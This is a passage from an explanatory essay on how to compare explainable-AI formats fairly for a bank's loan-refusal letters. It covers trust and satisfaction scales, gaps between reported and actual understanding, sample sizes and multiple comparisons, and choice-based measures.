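People reported the most trust when they had no explanation, but they followed the classifier's mistakes most often when they had a truthful one. Papenmeier suggests that people may follow a reason without much thought during the task and reflect on their trust only when they answer a questionnaire about it. The numbers are too small to be conclusive. If explanations made no difference, a gap as large as that between 4 of 14 and 1 of 23 would still appear about 6% of the time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had far more participants, and in their first experiment, higher confidence in the model did not come with an increase in following it.

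In some studies, more favourable ratings went with greater acceptance of the algorithm's output. In the small nutrition-app experiment by Eiband and colleagues, both empty and real reasons raised trust, and more people then chose the recommended salad. In the FCA's study, participants given only the available data accepted about 54% of the five decisions, while those given the combined explanation and the rule accepted about 61%. The second group was also much more likely to find the information sufficient.

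Only two of the five decisions were correct, though, so someone who judged every decision correctly would have accepted 40% of them. A lender that looked only at satisfaction and acceptance would have chosen the explanation that left its customers least able to contest a mistake. Confidence ratings would also have been misleading, because people who saw the rule were more likely to feel able to challenge a wrong decision but less likely to challenge one.

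## What does a rating measure, and how can a survey compare formats fairly?

Whether the FCA's results count against satisfaction ratings depends on what a lender wants the ratings for.

Some ratings matter in themselves. Nina may never need to predict another loan decision, but she will remember whether the bank seemed to treat her fairly, and a loan officer who dislikes a tool may stop opening it. A bank can use an opinion survey to learn which of two letters applicants find fairer, or which screen its staff would rather use, and a comprehension test couldn't show those answers to be wrong.

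Other ratings stand in for something that is harder to measure. A bank that asks people whether they understand a decision usually wants to know whether they actually do, and a rating is easier to collect than a test result. Ratings used this way need to be checked against people's performance. Willingness to use a system is partly an attitude and partly a forecast of behaviour that the bank can later observe.

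A company can sometimes raise ratings by giving people empty reasons, without treating anyone better, which weakens the case for ratings as a goal. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) also warn, in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, that trust may be open to manipulation separately from a system's accuracy. A bank can reasonably want its customers to feel fairly treated, but not as a result of an explanation that tells them nothing.

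### What do the common scales capture?

The trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most often dates from 2000, when Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed it for automated systems. It has 12 statements, which people usually rate from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Many researchers reverse the answers to the distrust statements and average all 12.

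In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested whether the score changes with a system's performance. They had 270 people read about a self-driving car, an assistant that recommends phone plans or a medical diagnosis app, which had worked either well or badly. Good performance raised trust by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations. For the medical app, the average score was 4.66 after good performance and 2.66 after bad. The scores also strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations, though people rated both in the same survey. Scores clearly change with performance when people know how well a system has worked, but Nina doesn't have that information about her bank's system.

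It is less clear that the 12 answers belong in one score. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people observe and rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. A single trust score fitted the answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of statements but averaged all 12 answers into one score.

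A single score that combines trust and distrust answers barely distinguishes strong mixed feelings from no opinion, which can affect a comparison of formats. Suppose Nina rates all twelve statements 6 because she finds the bank's system dependable but is wary of its purpose. Her answers to the five distrust statements are reversed to 2, so her average is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 ≈ 4.3. Someone with no opinion who ticks 4 throughout gets 4.0.

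Trust and distrust may be less separate than this suggests. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), the two scores had a correlation of −0.6, where −1 would mean perfect opposites. But both scores were noisy, with reliabilities of 0.73 and 0.68 out of 1, and the standard correction for noise gives −0.6 / √(0.73 × 0.68) ≈ −0.85. Some of the remaining difference may come from wording, because all the distrust statements are negative and people may answer negative statements differently from positive ones whatever the topic. Reporting both scores is still sensible, because it takes no extra effort and readers can combine them.

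Another statement is "I am familiar with the system". An explanation could raise agreement with it, and so raise the trust score a little, without making anybody trust the system more. Researchers also often reword the statements to suit their study. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify their trust questionnaires, usually without checking that the new version still works.

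#### Satisfaction, transparency and the rest

Hoffman and colleagues introduced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system. The scale therefore measures a feeling, and it would be unfair to fault it for not measuring actual understanding.

*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces the eight statements in a version about trained models. People rate whether the explanations are satisfactory, detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals, and whether they now understand how the model works and how to use it. The last two statements are that the explanations show how accurate the model is and help people judge when to trust it. Nina can report whether a letter seems complete to her, but not whether it is complete. If she agrees with the last statement, she believes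 she could recognise a bad decision, and a researcher can test that belief by showing her one.

Silva and colleagues wrote their own questionnaire partly because they thought Hoffman's satisfaction scale was for experts. According to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), that scale is for the system's users, and experts use a separate checklist to assess an explanation's "goodness".

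Silva and colleagues aimed to measure transparency, usability and simulatability, which is whether someone could reproduce the agent's reasoning. They used a factor analysis, which produced three groups of statements, to cut their questionnaire from 30 statements to 14. The label "transparency" doesn't fit its group very well, because most of the five statements are about applying the explanations, such as "I had trouble using the explanations to answer the question". All five are worded negatively and the other nine positively, so this group too may reflect wording rather than a separate quality. The simulatability statements are more coherent, but they measure what people believe they could do.

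The researchers left validation to later work, and the shorter version changes one result. The counterfactual scored significantly higher than no explanation with all 30 statements, but with 14, the only significant difference they report is between the counterfactual and the probability scores.

### What do people mean by "I understand"?

Silva and colleagues asked participants to rate how much they agreed with each suggestion and how well they understood it, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.79. The correlation between reported understanding and answering correctly was only 0.13. People who already agree with a suggestion can easily think of a reason for it, and they may count that as understanding the agent. (Bad suggestions may also have been harder to understand, since their explanations had to justify a wrong answer.) If Nina disagrees with the bank's refusal, she may report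 that she doesn't understand it even though she could recite the rule.

Interviews show how much the meaning of a rating can vary. For *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed 24 people about either an Austrian algorithm that predicts whether job-seekers will find work or a wristband that monitors older people's health. Participants rated their understanding of the system from 1 to 5, asked questions for up to half an hour, voted on whether to adopt it, and then rated their understanding again.

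Before asking any questions, only four of the 24 participants reported that they did not understand the system well. A job counsellor justified a high rating by describing the algorithm's purpose and how it might classify people. Another participant mentioned hearing a lot about AI on late-night television. The two ratings look alike in an average, but only the counsellor's reflects knowledge of the system.

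Most ratings of understanding did not change after the explanations, and six fell. One participant explained, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." The counsellor's rating also fell, as the counsellor became more critical of a system that had at first seemed convincing. Nine people became more confident in their vote, but they were not consistently the people who felt they understood more. A lower rating can therefore mean that an explanation corrected someone's overconfidence, which is a reason to ask participants what they mean by their rating.

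The wording of a survey statement also affects what it measures. In Shymanski and colleagues' pension experiment, people who made smaller errors in the final test tended to give higher ratings to statements about how much the explanations had helped (correlation −0.32). Ratings of enjoyment and satisfaction with the agent were almost unrelated to error (−0.07). Asking about help seems better than asking about enjoyment, but ratings of help may still mostly reflect how well people thought they had done. These ratings did not differ significantly between the empty explanations and the useful ones.

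### What has to stay the same when the format changes?

Even with a perfect rating scale, a comparison of formats is misleading if the explanations differ in more than format. Differences in content, length, visual polish and the accuracy of the underlying model distort the comparison most.

*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* shows how much content can matter within a single format. Participants chose between two sentences about a loan decision, one of which mentioned an additional feature of the application. They preferred the sentence with the extra feature 69% of the time when the loan was accepted and 80% when it was rejected. If that sentence had been a chart, the researchers might have attributed the preference to the format. The preferred sentence was also longer, so a strict test of content would compare it with a sentence of the same length that added nothing useful.

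Researchers can hold content fixed by writing every format from the same list of facts. Nina's feature-importance list has three facts: the contributions of her debts, her income and her missed payment. A sentence, a table or a bar chart can present all three equally well. Readers should be able to answer the same questions from any of these formats, and the researchers can check this before the study starts.

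This doesn't work for every pair of formats. Nina's three numbers don't include the thresholds that a decision tree needs. Adding them would introduce new facts, so any comparison between her list and a tree is partly about content. A tree's contents can be written as a paragraph, though, as in Tambwekar and Gombolay's driving study.

Equalising polish is harder. A designer's chart will probably get higher ratings than a programmer's first attempt at a sentence, so each format should get the same number of rounds of testing and revision. The simplest way to equalise accuracy is to use the same model and the same decisions for every format, as Herm and colleagues did with their brain-scan network.

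#### Changing one feature at a time

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, presented all explanations in the same format, as lists of if-then rules, and varied their complexity. Participants used the rules to choose meals or medicines for aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They had to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation against the rules, or decide whether changing one fact would make a difference.

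In separate experiments, the researchers varied the length of the list, the number of times a term appeared, and the number of new concepts. A concept either had its own name and definition or was written out in full each time. After every question, participants rated the explanation from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard to use).

| Change to the explanation | Extra time for a correct answer | Change in difficulty rating |
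|---|---|---|
| One more line | about 1 second | +0.05 |
| One more new concept | about 6 seconds | +0.18 to +0.25 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | 8 to 13 seconds less | −0.12 to −0.23 |

The ranges cover the food and medicine versions. The paper's text and tables appear to swap the two names, but the effects here point the same way in both versions. The last row is surprising because programmers and lawyers define terms to make long rules easier to read. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the list harder to scan.

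None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The ratings tracked how long the work took and were a poor guide to whether people got it right. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, which is probably why the changes affected response time instead. They also note that online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, which may be why participants disliked slow explanations.

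The sample limits the findings further. Only 367 of the 900 recruits stayed in the analysis; most of the others had failed the practice questions. The results describe people who could already use such rules, but a bank can't exclude customers who find its letter confusing.

The type of question sometimes affected ratings more than the explanation did. In the experiments on length and repeated terms, difficulty ratings were 0.8 to 1.0 points higher for questions about changing a fact than for prediction questions. Adding eight lines to the list raised them by only about 0.4. The same format could therefore get quite different ratings in two surveys with different tasks.

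### How many people does a comparison need?

Small groups make it hard to tell a real difference between formats from chance. If two groups each have n people, the gap between their average ratings has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. The gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it reaches 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of getting that far, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes about 2.8:

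smallest difference reliably found ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

With 86 people per group, this is 2.8 × √(2/86) ≈ 0.43. The table applies the formula to four of the experiments, assuming equal group sizes.

| Experiment | People per group | Smallest difference reliably found |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon loan study | 86 | 0.43 |
| Silva and colleagues | 36 | 0.66 |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | 58 | 0.52 |
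| FCA | 2,215 | 0.08 |

Individual ratings on a five-point scale often vary by about a point around the average, so the loan study could reliably detect differences of about 0.4 points. In Silva and colleagues' experiment, total scores typically varied by about 30 points within a group, so it could reliably detect differences of about 20 points (0.66 × 30). The 13-point gap between the counterfactual and the tree could therefore easily be real without reaching significance.

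A non-significant difference is therefore poor evidence that two formats are equally good. An equivalence test can provide better support. Researchers decide beforehand the largest difference that would be unimportant, then test whether the true difference is smaller. Shymanski and colleagues set this limit at half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the agent was equivalent for empty and useful explanations (p = 0.048). Ratings of how much the explanations helped were neither significantly different nor equivalent, so that comparison was inconclusive.

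#### The problem of many comparisons

At the 5% level, about one in 20 comparisons will look significant even if the formats make no difference. Eight formats form 28 pairs, so a researcher who tests them all should expect 1.4 false alarms on average. The Carnegie Mellon experiment had seven conditions, four ratings and two loan outcomes. Comparing every pair of conditions on each rating within each outcome would take 21 × 4 × 2 = 168 tests, and about eight would look significant even if none of the formats mattered.

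The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The tables in Lage and colleagues' paper contain 66 tests, so a result would need a p-value below 0.05 / 66 ≈ 0.0008 to count as significant. Silva and colleagues used Tukey's test, a less strict correction designed for comparing every pair of groups.

Corrections also make real differences harder to find. With a Bonferroni correction for 28 pairs, the 2.8 in the formula rises to about 4.0, and a survey with groups of 36 could reliably detect only differences of more than 0.9 standard deviations. Choosing two or three important comparisons in advance is usually better than testing every pair and correcting for it.

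### What can people's choices reveal?

People give up nothing when they rate something, so economists often prefer to observe what they choose, especially when the choice has consequences. Ramon and colleagues' conjoint study used choices, but its participants chose on behalf of an imaginary consumer.

In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. An AI predicted which borrowers were likely to default. Participants could choose to see its predictions and, in many conditions, an explanation. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the predictions but only about 45% chose the explanations.

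Some participants earned a larger bonus if the loans were repaid. They were more eager than the others to see the predictions but more likely to avoid the explanations, particularly when they knew that the explanations might mention race and gender. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, the difference in avoidance was about 10 percentage points. This difference almost disappeared when the researcher replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. Participants who learned that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation.

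A satisfaction survey could easily miss that people avoid some explanations. They can sincerely rate an explanation as clear and still prefer not to see it, because it would make them uncomfortable about a profitable decision. If a bank judged formats by how often its staff opened them, a format that exposed discrimination might rank lower because it was informative.

In a second experiment, Chan asked people how much they would pay for an explanation. The preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), specifies that participants state the highest price they would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. They buy the explanation at the drawn price if it is no higher than the price they stated. Participants do best to state their true maximum, because they may miss an explanation worth buying if they bid too low and may overpay if they bid too high.

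In one experiment, an AI had labelled a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had not worked for two years. Participants named a price for an explanation that would reveal whether the employment gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants now had grounds to ignore the label if it was based on the gap. But the average price fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the experiment guided people through the reasoning, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

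Choices reveal what people want, but people may want too little of something that would help them, so choices need checking against performance just as ratings do. Chan's experiments don't compare a chart with a sentence, although researchers could use bids to do so. In the investment game in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people offered an average of 1.77 game coins for AI advice with an explanation and 1.01 for advice without one. Offers were significantly higher than for unexplained advice when the explanation was global or described the AI's performance, but only marginally so when it listed features.

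### A fair comparison for Nina's bank

Suppose the bank decides by its three-test tree and wants to know whether to explain refusals in sentences or diagrams. It also wants to know whether to give reasons or a counterfactual. It can separate the two questions by writing four letters:

| Content | Sentence | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | "You have missed fewer than two payments, but you owe more than €10,000 and earn less than €40,000." | Three boxes with the same three facts, leading to "refused" |
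| Counterfactual | "We would have approved the loan if you had owed €10,000 or less." | Two boxes: "€14,000 owed: refused" and "€10,000 or less owed: approved" |

The diagrams leave out the rest of the tree because the sentences also omit it. One control group would receive a refusal with no reason, and another would receive a refusal with a reason that gives no information. All six letters would mention that the decision was automated. The bank would pilot each letter the same number of times with people who resemble its applicants before revising it.

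The bank would randomly assign one letter to each person. With 400 people in each group, or 2,400 in total, the study could reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two letters. Comparing sentences with diagrams would be more sensitive, because it combines both kinds of content and has 800 people on each side. That comparison could detect a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations, even with a correction for two main comparisons (form and content).

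Participants would rate fairness, trust and distrust before answering any test questions, because tests can change ratings. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their understanding lower after a test. The control group, which would get a refusal without an explanation, would rate only the decision and the bank. Everyone would also write down why the bank had refused the loan, which would help to show what they meant by a high rating.

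The bank would then ask prediction questions with "can't tell" as an option, such as whether Nina would get the loan if she owed €9,000. People who read the counterfactual can work out that she would, but the reasons alone don't settle it, so "can't tell" is the right answer for people who read only those. Sentences and diagrams with the same content would share an answer key, which keeps that comparison fair. To compare reasons with counterfactuals, the bank would instead count how many people know what its system would actually do.

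Participants would then judge six more refusals in the same format, three of them mistaken, and earn money for each correct judgement. Some mistakes would come from wrong data and others from a relevant fact that the tree does not use, such as large savings. Somebody who challenged every refusal would be right about only half of them and so earn only half the available money.

People would see all four letters only at the end, when they would choose the one they would want to receive. This would add a direct preference without affecting the earlier answers. A week later, the bank could ask what they remember, since an applicant may need the letter's advice long after reading it. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, which compares a small tree, a complete tree and a risk table, also includes a memory test, along with measures of learning time and errors.

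The diagrams might produce better predictions while the sentences seem fairer. Before it collects data, the bank should decide which result would matter more. Otherwise it could pick the measure that favours the letter it already sends.
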